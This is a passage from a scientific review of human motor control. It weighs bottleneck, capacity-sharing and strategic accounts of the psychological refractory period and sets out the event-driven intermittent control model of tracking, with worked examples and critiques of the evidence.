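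The worked example shows why capacity sharing is hard to tell from a bottleneck. At a 50 millisecond interval, the person starts selecting the first response at 100 milliseconds and identifies the second stimulus at 150, with 100 milliseconds of work left on the first selection. If each selection now gets half the capacity, that work takes 200 milliseconds, so the first selection ends at 350 and RT1 is 450 instead of 350. By then the person has also done 100 milliseconds of work on the second selection, and they do the last 50 at full speed. The second selection ends at 400 milliseconds, the response comes at 500, and RT2 is 450.

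A bottleneck produces the same RT2. The two selections together need 300 milliseconds at full capacity, and the person uses full capacity from 100 milliseconds on, so the work ends at 400 milliseconds however the person divides that capacity, provided that the first selection finishes first. A −1 slope in RT2 therefore does not prove that the central stage is serial. RT1 can distinguish the two accounts. If the first task keeps a share *k* of the capacity, RT1 rises by *W*(1/*k* − 1), where *W* is the wait that a bottleneck would impose. In the example, RT1 rises by 100 milliseconds if the first task keeps half the capacity and by 25 if it keeps 80%. If it keeps all the capacity, RT1 does not rise and the model becomes a bottleneck.

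This makes capacity sharing the more general theory, and it can explain a steady RT1 if people give the first task all their capacity. Researchers usually instruct them to do so when they tell them to put the first task first. People might well do this without being told, because in the example an even split delays the first response by 100 milliseconds without making the second any earlier.

Some experiments have found that a harder second task slows the first response. According to *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (den Otter, Dame and colleagues, 2026), such results fit capacity sharing, but bottleneck theorists can explain them too. These theorists suggest that the second stimulus begins to activate its response automatically, in parallel with the first task, and that only the final identification of the response is serial. By the calculation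 above, a longer second selection does not change RT1 if the shares are fixed, because the second selection is still unfinished when the first one ends. Under capacity sharing, RT1 should therefore rise only if people give a harder second task a larger share.

### Postponement as a strategy

David Meyer and David Kieras doubted that there was such a central limit, at least for practised tasks. In their adaptive executive control models, a person first learns a task as a set of verbal instructions and then, with practice, converts these into rules that connect conditions directly to actions. After that, the person can apply the rules for two tasks at the same time, including the rules that select responses. On this account, a second response is late either because the person is still relying on the verbal instructions or because they are holding the second task back on purpose.

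Their best argument rests on the standard experiment's instruction to respond to the first stimulus first. Suppose a person in the worked example had no bottleneck and took 350 milliseconds over each task. At a 50 millisecond interval, the second response would follow the first by only 50 milliseconds on average. If each reaction time varied independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the second response would come first on about a quarter of trials. The safe way to obey the instruction is to hold the second task until the first is far enough along. If the person holds it just before selection and releases it when they have selected the first response, RT2 at every interval will be what a bottleneck would produce.

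*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* draws the same contrast between a bottleneck built into the brain and a decision to do the tasks one at a time. Both produce the same reaction time to the second stimulus (RT2), so the way to tell them apart is to remove the reasons for caution and see whether the delay goes away.

### Nearly perfect time-sharing after practice

Schumacher, Meyer, Kieras and colleagues tried this with eight students, one of whom they later excluded for making too many errors. In one task, the students heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". In the other, they saw a circle in one of three positions and pressed the matching key with the right hand. On trials with both tasks, the tone and the circle came together. The researchers told the students to treat the tasks as equally important and to respond in any order,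 and paid bonuses for fast, correct answers.

The students practised over five sessions, with 2,064 trials of each task in all. These are their average reaction times in blocks with one task only and on trials with both:

| Session | Tone alone (ms) | Tone with circle (ms) | Cost (ms) | Circle alone (ms) | Circle with tone (ms) | Cost (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 604 | 725 | 121 | 306 | 352 | 46 |
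| 3 | 509 | 566 | 57 | 294 | 322 | 28 |
| 4 | 475 | 507 | 32 | 287 | 300 | 13 |
| 5 | 445 | 456 | 11 | 279 | 283 | 4 |

Neither final slowdown was statistically different from zero. Schumacher and colleagues had expected a bottleneck to slow one or both tasks by at least 100 milliseconds throughout. In the last session, people made slightly more errors with both tasks than with one (5.4% against 3.1% for the tones), so they may have gained a small part of their speed by being less accurate.

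They then brought the same students back for a standard PRP experiment, in which the tone came first and had priority, and the circle followed after 50 to 1,000 milliseconds. The old pattern returned, with responses to the circle slow at short intervals and normal at the longest. Errors on the circle task rose from 2.6% to 12% as the interval shortened. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the instructions caused the delay, since the same people had just done the same two tasks together with almost no loss of performance.

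In a third experiment, 11 new participants practised with a more confusing rule for the keys, which made the visual task about as slow as the tone task. After six sessions, five of them were on average 14 milliseconds slower when doing both tasks together than when doing one at a time, two were 54 milliseconds slower, and four were still 165 milliseconds slower. Schumacher and colleagues attributed these differences to how cautiously people scheduled the tasks.

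### A hidden bottleneck

Defenders of the bottleneck can reply without changing their theory. Practice makes people faster at each task, and if selecting a response becomes quick enough, the first selection may finish before the second needs to start. The bottleneck would then still exist but cause no delay.

The first experiment does not rule this out. By the last session the students responded to the circle in 279 milliseconds and to the tone in 445. Suppose they took 100 milliseconds to identify the circle and 80 to select the key, finishing the selection at 180 milliseconds. If they also needed 180 milliseconds to identify the tone, they would begin to select the word just as the bottleneck became free, and neither response would be delayed. Schumacher and colleagues recognized this possibility and ran their other two experiments to address it.

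The PRP experiment does not fully rule out a hidden bottleneck, because it changed the timing as well as the instructions. With the same stage times, if the circle appears 150 milliseconds after the tone, the person identifies it 250 milliseconds after the tone. If execution of the spoken answer takes 100 milliseconds, they are selecting the word from 180 to 345 milliseconds, so selecting the response to the circle has to wait 95 milliseconds. A hidden bottleneck would therefore cause a delay at the intervals that Schumacher and colleagues used, whatever they told the students about priority. A cleaner test would vary the interval but keep the tasks equally important.

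The third experiment is harder to explain with a bottleneck. The two tasks took about the same time, so it is less likely that people finished one selection before they were ready for the other. If both selections had taken 150 milliseconds and been ready to start together, a bottleneck would have delayed one response by 150 milliseconds, an average delay of 75 milliseconds across the two tasks. The five best participants had an average delay of 14 milliseconds. A bottleneck could still produce that result if people perceived one stimulus much more slowly than the other and executed its response much more quickly, but this would be something of a coincidence.

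The differences between people do not clearly favour strategy over a bottleneck. People who were slower on single tasks showed much more dual-task interference, with a correlation of 0.81. A bottleneck would produce this correlation if slow people are slow at selecting responses, because their first selection would delay the second for longer. Caution could also produce it, because cautious people may be slow at everything.

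Dux and others later scanned people as they practised. According to Scientific American, the prefrontal cortex still appeared to handle the tasks one by one, but became about ten times faster. Dux told the magazine that people do not become able to multitask, but only "able to do each task very quickly". If selection took a tenth as long, the 150 milliseconds in the worked example would fall to 15, and the second response would wait at most 15 milliseconds. Slowdowns of 4 and 11 milliseconds are about that size. A small slowdown after practice is therefore poor evidence for or against a bottleneck, unless a researcher also knows how long selection takes by then.

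### Following each task through the brain

The main weakness of the 2006 scans was that they could not show which task a region was processing. Yue and colleagues, including René Marois from the 2006 study, overcame this in 2025 with a scanner that took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as fast as usual. Their 26 participants did two difficult tasks. In one, they moved their eyes to a different position for each of eight sounds. In the other, they pressed a key with a different finger for each of eight colours. The two stimuli came 300 or 1,500 milliseconds apart.

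For each task, the researchers trained a program to recognize which of the eight pairings the person was carrying out from the pattern of brain activity. A program trained on one task did not work on the other, so they could follow each task separately when both were under way.

Information about a sound appeared in the auditory cortex no later when the sound came second. In a network of frontal and parietal regions active in many kinds of demanding task, the first task ran on the same schedule as when people did it alone, but the second peaked about 700 milliseconds later than it did alone. The second response was 535 milliseconds slower at the short interval than at the long one. In people with a larger PRP, the second task tended to start later in this network (a correlation of 0.44), but not to peak later.

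This is much better evidence of a queue than the 2006 result, and it puts the queue after perception, as Pashler had. But it also makes selection harder to separate from execution. On slow trials, activity in the motor areas started at the usual time and lasted longer, as it did in the frontal and parietal network. Yue and colleagues infer that the motor areas help choose the response as well as produce it.

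The reaction times also allow an estimate of how long the bottleneck lasted. The researchers averaged over both task orders, so differences in perception time roughly cancel, and the wait should equal the selection time minus the 300 millisecond interval. A wait of 535 milliseconds implies a selection time of about 835 milliseconds, out of a total reaction time of just over a second. That is plausible for this task, because people had to remember which of eight arbitrary responses went with each stimulus, but it is a poor guide to how long people take to choose a direction for a joystick.

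Capacity sharing explains these results poorly. RT1 was only 32 milliseconds longer at the short interval than at the long one. By the formula given earlier, people sharing capacity would have kept about 94% of it on the first task, which is almost the same as making the second task wait.

The scans cannot distinguish a bottleneck from a strategy, because a person who chose to do the tasks one at a time would produce the same pattern. Yue and colleagues reject the strategy explanation, citing earlier experiments in which people queued the tasks even though doing them in parallel would have been more efficient and earned them more money. These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Schumacher and colleagues, who also paid people for speed and found that the delay nearly vanished. The amount of practice may explain the difference, and both Meyer and Kieras's theory and a hidden bottleneck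 are consistent with that explanation.

### Different orders on different trials

Yue and colleagues averaged over many trials, which can hide differences between them. Den Otter and colleagues tried to work out what happened on each trial. They reanalysed recordings of brain activity from 24 people who pressed one of three keys to indicate the colour of a central square and then judged whether a tone was high or low. The tone came 300 or 1,200 milliseconds after the square. They used the trials with the long interval to train a program to mark when encoding, a central operation and a response operation each began in each task.

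At the long interval, people nearly always began all three operations of the first task before any of the second. At the short interval, the program found six orders. In one, the person finished the first task before starting the second. In two others, they began to encode the tone early but began its central operation only after the response operation for the square. In the remaining three, they began the central operation for the tone before the response operation for the square, and in one of these, also before the central operation for the square. People differed in how often they used each order. Den Otter and colleagues conclude that no fixed architecture exists.

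That conclusion goes further than the data. A response-selection bottleneck allows the first three orders, since people can still perceive one stimulus while they deal with another. The other orders would contradict a bottleneck only if two central operations ran at the same time. The program marks when an operation begins but not when it ends, so one central operation could have finished before the other began. Den Otter and colleagues say that they did not examine whether individual operations ran in parallel. If the program's markings are accurate, they are still evidence against a queue that always takes the tasks in the order the stimuli arrive.

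The researchers also found that RT1 was shortest, but responses were less accurate, when people finished the first task before starting the second. They interpret this as an effect of strategy on performance, but speed may instead determine the order. With only 300 milliseconds between the stimuli, a person can finish the first task before starting the second only if they are quick, so fast trials will tend to fall into that group whatever the person intended. Hasty responses are also more likely to be wrong. Average RT1 was almost the same at the two intervals, at 567 and 571 milliseconds, so there is no sign that people generally slowed the first task by sharing capacity with the second.

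Den Otter and colleagues note that recent theories tend to accept both serial and parallel processing, and ask what leads people to use one or the other. Known influences include instructions about priority, task difficulty and how much overlap people expect. This mixed view seems a reasonable reading of the practice experiments, but it is harder to refute than a strict bottleneck, because nearly any result fits some mixture of the two.

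### Whether the limit is fixed

On the bottleneck account, people can never select two responses at once, but practice can make each selection faster. If practice halved the selection time in the worked example from 150 to 75 milliseconds, the longest interval between signals at which the second response is still delayed would also halve. A measured refractory duration would therefore depend on the task and the person's skill at it, and would not be a constant of the human brain.

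Under capacity sharing, total capacity is fixed, but people can vary how they divide it between the two tasks, which a strict queue rules out. At the 50 millisecond interval, a person could interrupt selection of the first response as soon as they had identified the second stimulus, and give all their capacity to selecting the second response. RT2 would then be 350 milliseconds, with no delay, while RT1 would rise to 500. If Meyer and Kieras are right, the limit is not fixed for well-practised tasks, and people wait because they are being careful or have been asked to respond in order. They could then learn not to wait.

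These differences matter more in tracking than in the laboratory tasks that produced them. When a target jumps one way and then back, the second jump makes the first correction wrong, and the person has not been asked to complete it. Someone who can reassign capacity, or choose which response to hold back, has good reason to drop the first correction and respond to the second jump at once. If practised people still respond late, that is evidence that the delay comes from a limit they cannot override rather than a choice to respond in order.

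## The case for event-driven intermittent control

In 2011 Peter Gawthrop, Ian Loram, Martin Lakie and Henrik Gollee published a model in which events trigger corrections, whereas most of the early sampled-data models made corrections at fixed intervals. Gawthrop and colleagues extended the model in 2014, and it is the fullest modern version of Craik's view. It specifies what happens during the open-loop part of an action and when the next correction can begin.

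### Estimating the state

The model starts from a standard continuous controller, which needs to know the object's state to choose a command. The state is everything that determines how the object will move next if nothing disturbs it. This is position for a first-order object, and both position and velocity for a second-order one. A person who sees only a dot has to work out the velocity.

A component called the observer does this with an internal model of the object. Write *x* for the state, *u* for the command and *y* for what the person sees. The object moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *A* describes how it moves by itself and *B* how it responds to the stick. The observer updates its estimate *x*ₒ by the rule

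d*x*ₒ/d*t* = *Ax*ₒ + *Bu* + *L*(*y* − *Cx*ₒ).

The first two terms give the change predicted by the internal model. In the last term, *Cx*ₒ is the position that the estimate implies, so the bracket is the difference between the observed and predicted positions. *L* sets how strongly this difference changes the estimate. With a high *L*, the estimate responds quickly to disturbances but also picks up more visual noise.

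The observer can treat a constant push on the object as one more unknown to estimate. When Gawthrop and colleagues removed this feature from a simulated controller, the controller never fully countered the push, and the object kept swinging.

The estimate is out of date by the person's delay *d*, so a predictor combines it with the effect of commands already on their way to the muscles to calculate the state *d* seconds later. If the dot is drifting at 20 millimetres a second with nothing acting on it, and the delay is 200 milliseconds, the predictor places the dot 4 millimetres further on. With an exact internal model and no disturbances, this removes the delay from the feedback loop. It cannot remove the delay in responding to a push that the person did not foresee.

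A continuous controller multiplies the predicted state *x*ₚ by a set of gains *k*, so that *u* = −*kx*ₚ at every moment. Gawthrop and colleagues choose the gains that minimize a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort. Kleinman and others showed in the 1960s that a controller of this kind explains people's average responses well, according to Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Motor System Need Intermittent Control?*

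### The system-matched hold

The intermittent controller uses the predicted state only at separate moments, called events. Between events it uses a substitute, the hold state *x*ₕ, and the control law becomes

*u* = −*kx*ₕ.

At each event the controller resets *x*ₕ to the predicted state. After that, *x*ₕ changes by the rule

d*x*ₕ/d*t* = (*A* − *Bk*)*x*ₕ.

Putting *u* = −*kx* into the equation for the object gives d*x*/d*t* = (*A* − *Bk*)*x*, so this rule describes how the state would change under the continuous controller if nothing disturbed it. The intermittent controller therefore makes the movement that the continuous controller would have made, but without using new information during the movement. Gawthrop and colleagues call this component a system-matched hold.

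A simpler controller would keep its command constant until the next event. Suppose the stick sets the dot's velocity, the dot is 10 millimetres from the target, and the controller moves it at 5 millimetres a second for every millimetre of error. If the dot kept its initial velocity of 50 millimetres a second for half a second, it would travel 25 millimetres and overshoot by 15. The next command would send it back at 75 millimetres a second, and it would overshoot by 22.5. With a system-matched hold, the velocity falls as the predicted gap closes, and after half a second the dot is 0.8 millimetres from the target.

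When the internal model is exact and events are evenly spaced, the length of the interval does not affect the stability of a controller with this hold. Gawthrop and colleagues only conjecture that the hold also suits irregular events.

If *e* is the mistake in the plan, meaning the difference between the hold state and the real state, subtracting one equation from the other gives d*e*/d*t* = *Ae*. The mistake therefore changes as the object would if nobody controlled it. For a first-order object that stays where the person leaves it, a 1 millimetre mistake stays 1 millimetre. For the simulated pendulum with a time constant of 0.92 seconds, a mistake grows about 1.7-fold in half a second.

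### When feedback resets the plan

The observer goes on estimating the state between events, and the controller compares this estimate with the hold state. It triggers an event when

(*x*ₕ − *x*ₒ)ᵀ*Q*(*x*ₕ − *x*ₒ) ≥ *q*².

The left side is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. *Q* sets the weight of each part of the state, and *q* is the threshold. If only position counts (with a weight of 1), an event occurs when the object is at least *q* away from where the plan puts it. If velocity counts too, modest errors in both can together trigger an event. For example, suppose a position error of 0.2 or a velocity error of 2 would be enough on its own. A position error of 0.15 and a velocity error of 1 give 0.75² + 0.5² = 0.81, which is below the limit of 1. If the velocity error rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.05 and the controller makes a correction.

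A jump of the target triggers an event because the model measures the state relative to the target. The jump therefore changes the observer's estimate, while the hold state continues as if the target had not moved. A large distance from the target does not trigger an event if the plan already accounts for that distance.

There is a second condition. If *t*ₙ is the time of one event and *t*ₙ₊₁ the time of the next, then

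*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ ≥ *T*,

where *T* is the minimum open-loop interval. This is the model's refractory period. If the target jumps again within *T* of the last event, the prediction error may go far past the threshold, but the controller does not act on it until *T* is over. A threshold alone would not cause refractoriness, as van de Kamp and colleagues point out, because a large second jump would pass it at once and start a new correction.

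With a threshold of zero, the controller corrects every *T* seconds. It does nearly the same when disturbances are large compared with the threshold. If the threshold and *T* are both zero, control is continuous. A record that a continuous controller fits perfectly would therefore refute only the claim that *T* is substantial, not the model in general.

Gawthrop and colleagues also give practical reasons for a minimum interval. It gives the controller up to *T* seconds to compute the next command, which makes the model a version of the single-channel bottleneck. It also simplifies prediction. If the delay is no longer than *T*, the commands still on their way to the muscles all come from one plan, so the controller can use a fixed formula instead of a running calculation over past commands.

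However, the time needed to compute a plan explains only part of the interval in the simulations. A controller with a delay of 140 milliseconds and a minimum interval of 350 milliseconds starts to respond 140 milliseconds after a jump, so it must have computed its response by then, but it ignores further jumps for another 210 milliseconds. Craik's operator would spend that time carrying out the action and looking at the result, whereas the model's equations simply impose the wait.

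The controller keeps receiving information about the object during the wait, because the observer and the trigger need it. Gawthrop and colleagues describe the 2011 version as "continuous attention with intermittent action". In the 2014 version, the observer can also run without input from the screen for a set time after each reading, relying on its internal model. In a simulation with a minimum interval of 0.5 seconds, removing this input for 0.1 seconds had little effect, but removing it for 0.5 seconds made control poor.

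### Responding to a jump and to a push

Gawthrop and colleagues compared event-triggered control with clock-triggered control by simulating an unstable second-order object. Without control, its position error grows about 2.7-fold every second. The minimum interval was 0.5 seconds, the threshold was 0.1, and there was no other delay. The target moved from 0 to 1 at 1.1 seconds, and a constant push of size 0.5 began at 5.1 seconds.

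The clock-driven controller took readings every half second. It had just taken one at 1.0 seconds when the target moved, so it did not respond until 1.5 seconds. The event-driven controller responded at 1.1 seconds, because the jump was ten times the threshold and no recent event delayed its response. It needed no further correction until the push began, because the object moved exactly as its internal model predicted. The clock-driven controller took eight readings in the same period.

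The push was harder for both controllers. It started a series of corrections that continued until the observer had estimated its strength. A push also takes time to cause a noticeable error. If the trigger uses only position and the observer tracks position accurately, the prediction error after *t* seconds is 0.5(cosh *t* − 1), which reaches 0.1 after 0.62 seconds. The clock-driven controller takes its next reading after 0.4 seconds. So an event-driven controller can respond later than a clock-driven one when an error builds up gradually, unless its trigger also uses velocity.

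By the same formula, the controller would detect the push after 0.2 seconds with a threshold of 0.01 and after 1.8 seconds with a threshold of 1. Gawthrop and colleagues tried both thresholds and found, as expected, that better control required more events.

Two further simulations each included a delay of 0.4 seconds. In one, the delay came between reading the state and acting, and in the other it came between the event and the reading. The responses to the target's jump were identical, so the reaction time to a single jump cannot show how long a person waits before taking in the new position. Adding a second jump can reveal this wait, because a controller that has not yet taken its reading will respond to both jumps together.

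### Paired jumps in the model

To reproduce Vince's result, Gawthrop and colleagues simulated a first-order object with a target that jumped away and returned after 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 seconds. The minimum interval was again 0.5 seconds. The controller followed the two longer pulses on time but responded to the two shorter ones as if they had lasted 0.5 seconds, so its second response was 0.3 seconds late for the 0.2-second pulse and 0.4 seconds late for the 0.1-second pulse. These delays match the refractory rule's slope of −1. The simulation shows that the model can represent the effect, but it is not independent evidence for the model, because the minimum interval guarantees the late response.

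A slope of −1 also depends on the controller being free when the first jump occurs. In the double-step simulations by van de Kamp and colleagues, with a delay of 140 milliseconds and a minimum interval of 350 milliseconds, the slope was only −0.5 when the threshold was zero and the controller made corrections as often as it could.

The slope halves because such a controller starts a new plan every 350 milliseconds whether or not the target has moved. The first jump has to wait for the next start, which may be anything up to 350 milliseconds away. If the target jumps back before then, the controller misses both jumps. It therefore responds to both only when the first wait is shorter than the interval between the jumps, and in those cases the first wait is half that interval on average. The next plan starts 350 milliseconds later, so the second jump waits

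ISI/2 + 350 − ISI = 350 − ISI/2

milliseconds on average. Adding the delay of 140 milliseconds gives these averages for target reversals that get two responses:

| Interval between jumps (ms) | RT2, one event per jump (ms) | RT1, constant corrections (ms) | RT2, constant corrections (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 440 | 165 | 465 |
| 100 | 390 | 190 | 440 |
| 200 | 290 | 240 | 390 |
| 300 | 190 | 290 | 340 |
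| 350 | 140 | 315 | 315 |
| 500 | 140 | 315 | 315 |

By this calculation, constant corrections should also make RT1 rise with the interval, but RT1 stays at 140 milliseconds if each jump triggers one event. RT1 is therefore a useful check on any explanation of a shallow slope. Van de Kamp and colleagues found that people's RT1 did not depend on the interval, which is hard to reconcile with a pure clock.

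Noise produces slopes between −1 and −0.5. It sometimes pushes the prediction error past the threshold shortly before the first jump, which delays even the first response. The more often this happens, the more the controller behaves like a clock-driven one. With enough noise, first and second responses no longer differ systematically, and the slope is close to zero.

The sampling delay, a brief wait between the event and the controller's reading of the target, also changes the result at the shortest intervals. Gawthrop and colleagues added it for cases where the model smooths the target's movement, as a sensory system might. The trigger then reacts before the smoothed target has reached its new position, so a controller that read the target immediately would make too small a movement. If the target jumps back during the delay, the controller reads a target that has already partly returned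 and makes a smaller movement.

In the simulations, the target jumped from 0 to 1 and then back to 0.5. When it stayed at 1 for 200 milliseconds, the controller made a full-sized first movement and sustained it for 500 milliseconds. When it stayed at 1 for only 100 milliseconds, the first movement became smaller as the sampling delay increased from 90 to 150 milliseconds. Barrett and Glencross had observed such reduced movements in people.

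Van de Kamp and colleagues found that adding a sampling delay also makes RT2 peak when the interval between the jumps equals that delay, and fall at shorter intervals. They added the delay to reproduce Barrett and Glencross's result, so matching that result does not test the delay. A better test would be whether the same delay explains both the interval at which RT2 peaks and the interval below which people's movements become smaller.

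The model is therefore compatible with any slope between −1 and 0, with or without a peak, which van de Kamp and colleagues concede "precludes unambiguous interpretation of the results". But in all these versions except the noisiest, the delay in RT2 disappears once the interval between stimuli reaches *T*. Van de Kamp and colleagues therefore estimate the open-loop interval from the refractory duration and use the slope only to infer what triggers events.

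### Why the model resembles continuous control

Because of the system-matched hold, the intermittent and continuous controllers give the same command unless something unexpected happens. They respond differently to disturbances, but the difference is small at low frequencies.

A controller that takes regular readings can correctly represent only disturbances below half its sampling frequency. For the 170 millisecond interval that Gawthrop and colleagues fitted to one person's balancing, this limit is 2.9 Hz, close to the frequency at which the two controllers began to differ. Faster disturbances appear in the output at the wrong frequency, an effect called aliasing. At this interval, a 5 Hz disturbance appears at 0.9 Hz. The observer reduces aliasing by smoothing out fast changes before the controller takes its reading, and most of the power in the person's response was at low frequencies,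 where the two controllers agree.

The method of analysis also hides the difference. Researchers repeat the same disturbance, average the responses, and keep only the frequencies that the disturbance contained, which removes whatever varies between repetitions. An event-driven controller may correct at different moments in each repetition, so much of the evidence for events ends up in the remnant. Gollee and colleagues later tried to explain the remnant with three sampling settings instead of about 100 noise amplitudes.

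Gawthrop and colleagues also had to use a fixed clock in their frequency analysis, because the mathematics was readily available only for regular intervals. The close match therefore applies to clock-driven control. An event-driven controller with a high threshold might differ more from a continuous one.

### What people might gain from waiting

An intermittent controller is slower to respond to many disturbances, so its supporters have to explain what people gain from it. For the simulated controller with a delay of 140 milliseconds and a first-order object, the quarter-cycle calculation gives a bandwidth of at most about 1.8 Hz. If the controller also waits an average of 175 milliseconds, half of a 350 millisecond interval, before responding to a disturbance, the limit falls to about 0.8 Hz. Waiting also reduces the stability margin, the amount of extra delay or error the controller can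 tolerate before it loses control of the object.

Loram and colleagues argue that people gain flexibility in return. If the object, the muscles and the goal stay the same, a person can work out the gains beforehand and use them to calculate each command quickly. But someone who meets an obstacle, feels pain or is pushed unexpectedly may need a different goal or way of moving. The best choice can depend on the body's position at that moment. Storing a solution for every situation would be inefficient, so the person works one out when it is needed. This takes time and has to happen between sensing the state and acting on it.

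The argument comes from engineering, where some controllers repeatedly solve an optimization problem as they run, for instance to find the best command within a motor's limits. An intermittent controller can carry out one plan while it computes the next. In a version of the model with limits on movement or force, the controller solves an optimization problem at each event to decide where the new plan should start.

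Loram and colleagues also argue that people need to choose one action at a time. A person cannot bend and straighten the same knee at once, and even compatible actions, such as walking and pointing, can interfere with each other. Once the person has chosen an action, the nervous system may need to suppress the alternatives long enough for that action to take effect. In this account, the refractory period is the time this suppression lasts.

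Loram and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on the basal ganglia, groups of cells deep in the brain that constantly inhibit possible actions and release one of them. Faster responses, after about 60 to 120 milliseconds, would bypass this circuit. The anatomy makes the proposal plausible, but they do not show that the basal ganglia set the interval between corrections in a tracking task.

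A person may also learn about a changing object more easily when their commands do not depend on its latest movements. Under continuous feedback, the command and the object affect each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Van de Kamp and colleagues suggest that this may be why deliberately intermittent control worked particularly well when a joystick's sensitivity changed unexpectedly.

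These are good reasons to spend time on planning, but they do not show that people have to ignore feedback while they plan. A person could keep making adjustments with the old gains while working out new gains in the background. Suppressing alternative actions does not necessarily prevent small adjustments to the chosen one. Van de Kamp and colleagues reply that choosing outside the main feedback loop would be slower, because each new choice would take effect only as fast as the continuous controller could respond to it. This is a drawback of planning in the background, but neither they nor Loram and colleagues show that it is larger than the drawback of waiting.

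Most of the simulations do not test the benefit of waiting. In the examples with jumps and pushes, Gawthrop and colleagues set the gains *k* beforehand and never changed them. The controller had nothing to choose during the minimum interval, so the simulations show only the disadvantages of waiting. A fair test would change the object or the goal unexpectedly and compare an intermittent controller that computes new plans with a continuous one that updates its gains in the background.

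### Assumptions the model leaves untested

The hold, the observer and the predictor all rely on an internal model of the object. The basic simulations assume this model is exact, but a person's is very unlikely to be. Gawthrop (2018), in *Sensitivity Properties of Intermittent Control*, calculated what happens when the model is wrong. If the object is unstable, each plan drifts away from the real movement until the error triggers an event, and the cycle repeats. The object can settle into a repeating swing, with a period that depends on how wrong the model is and a size proportional to the threshold.

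In one simulation, when the object responded to commands with 80% of the strength the controller assumed, the controller settled into a cycle with an event every 1.8 seconds. At 120%, events came every 1.5 seconds and alternated in direction, so a full swing took about 3 seconds. At 170%, the movement never settled into a regular cycle. However, when the internal model left out a quick oscillation in the object's response, the intermittent controller kept the swing within limits, while the continuous controller became unstable. So when a person's internal model is incomplete, intermittent control does not always reduce stability.

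These results lead to predictions that researchers could test in people. Telling someone to accept larger errors should raise the threshold and make the swings larger, while changing the joystick's strength should change how long each swing lasts until the person adapts. Gawthrop acknowledged that the analysis still needed to be tested experimentally. In a simulated standing body with three joints, errors of 10% in the assumed strength produced swings with periods of 0.76 and about 1.5 seconds, or 1.3 and 0.7 Hz. Both frequencies fall within the 0.2 to 2 Hz range of the human balance oscillation that Loram, Gollee and colleagues (2022) examined in *Is intermittent control the source of the non-linear oscillatory component*. Because that range is so wide, the agreement is only weak support for the model.

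The model does not predict the length of the minimum interval. Van de Kamp and colleagues expect it to increase with the feedback delay, because prediction is most efficient when the interval is longer than the delay, but this gives only a lower limit. Researchers therefore set the interval separately for each use. It was 500 milliseconds in the worked example and 350 in the double-step simulations. The fit to one person's balancing gave 170 milliseconds, although people's refractory duration with the same kind of object was about 550. In another fit, Gawthrop and colleagues set the minimum to only 100 milliseconds, but the thresholds produced open-loop intervals of around a second.

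These values do not strictly contradict one another, because a minimum interval, a clock's interval and the time between events are different quantities. But good fits with such different settings cannot all count as evidence for a single refractory period. A stricter test would estimate *T* from a person's responses to paired jumps, then use that value, unadjusted, to predict how that person balances.

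In the equations, the minimum interval also applies whichever way the target moves. But in first- and second-order tasks, van de Kamp and colleagues found that second responses were late only when the target reversed direction. They suggest that for a second jump in the same direction, people only need to adjust the existing plan. If so, people can change a plan before the minimum interval is over, which the equations do not allow.

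## Other accounts of what starts a correction

In the event-driven model, a large prediction error starts a correction, but only after a minimum interval has passed. Many researchers agree that people make separate corrections but doubt that a refractory period of several hundred milliseconds spaces them out. They have proposed that people plan at a fast, steady rate, that they ignore small errors, that they let an unstable body swing back by itself, or that they wait until they have enough evidence that something is wrong.

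### A fast planning clock

Neilson, Neilson and O'Dwyer (1988), in *Internal Models and Intermittency*, divided tracking into three stages that run in parallel. Sensory analysis and response execution work continuously, while response planning works in steps that typically last 100 to 200 milliseconds. A person finishes one plan before beginning the next. In continuous tracking there is always something to plan, so the plans follow one another at a steady rate, as if timed by a clock.

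In each step, the person predicts the target's movement at least one reaction time ahead. They also predict the path of the dot they control, by adding the movement they have just planned to the position they see now. They then plan a path that brings the dot from its predicted course onto the target's, and internal models convert this path into muscle commands. Neilson and colleagues compare the problem to shooting at a moving target from a moving platform.

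From these assumptions they derived how closely people should follow target movements of different frequencies, and compared the results with measured tracking. They accept that a continuous model may fit such data just as well, but argue that their model has the advantage of also explaining the PRP, because a second signal that arrives during planning has to wait. They think people can divide their capacity between two plans but respond soonest if they make one plan at a time, so they do not regard this queue as a fixed limit.

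The model also suits aimed movements, which take longer when the target is further away or smaller. Fitts described this relationship in 1954, and later researchers explained it by dividing the movement into submovements of equal duration and equal relative accuracy. If each submovement removes three quarters of the remaining distance, a person who starts 80 millimetres from the centre of a target needs two submovements to get within 5 millimetres, and one who starts 320 millimetres away needs three. Each fourfold increase in distance therefore adds one planning step, which agrees with Fitts's finding that movement time rises with the logarithm of distance. Bye and Neilson (2008), in *The BUMP model of response planning*, later applied predictive planning to the speed and accuracy of aimed movements, with plans that look a variable distance ahead.

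However, total movement times cannot show how long a planning step lasts. Submovements of 200 milliseconds that each cover three quarters of the remaining distance take as long overall as submovements of 100 milliseconds that each cover half.

Reaction times suggest that the steps would have to be short. The response to an unexpected jump has to wait for the next tick of the clock, and planning it then takes a full step, so the total delay is between one and two steps. With steps of 100 milliseconds, the delay is 100 to 200 milliseconds, which fits within a typical reaction time of 250. With steps of 200 milliseconds, it is 200 to 400 milliseconds, even before adding the time signals take to travel through the nerves.

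Late second responses are harder to explain if the planner works in shorter steps. A planner with 100 millisecond steps should respond normally to a second jump that comes at least 100 milliseconds after the first, but Vince's participants were still about 110 milliseconds late when the jumps were 300 milliseconds apart. This is the main objection to short steps, and it applies even to steps of 200 milliseconds.

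Wolpert, Miall and colleagues (1992), in *Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking*, rejected any fixed clock because the rate of corrective movements changes from moment to moment, depending on the size of the movements and how long the screen takes to show them. This is good evidence against a clock that starts a visible movement at every tick, but weaker evidence against a fast planner, because a person could plan no change for several steps or plan several small changes that merge into one movement. Regular planning could therefore produce irregular movements, which makes the fast-planner theory hard to test from movement records alone.

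### Errors that people ignore

A person may also pause because the error is too small to be worth correcting. Engineers use the term deadzone for a range of input that a system ignores, which in tracking is the distance on either side of the target within which a person makes no correction. Craik considered this explanation unlikely because people can see errors much smaller than the ones they allow to build up before a correction, and because a deadzone should make the rate of corrections depend on how fast and how far the target moves.

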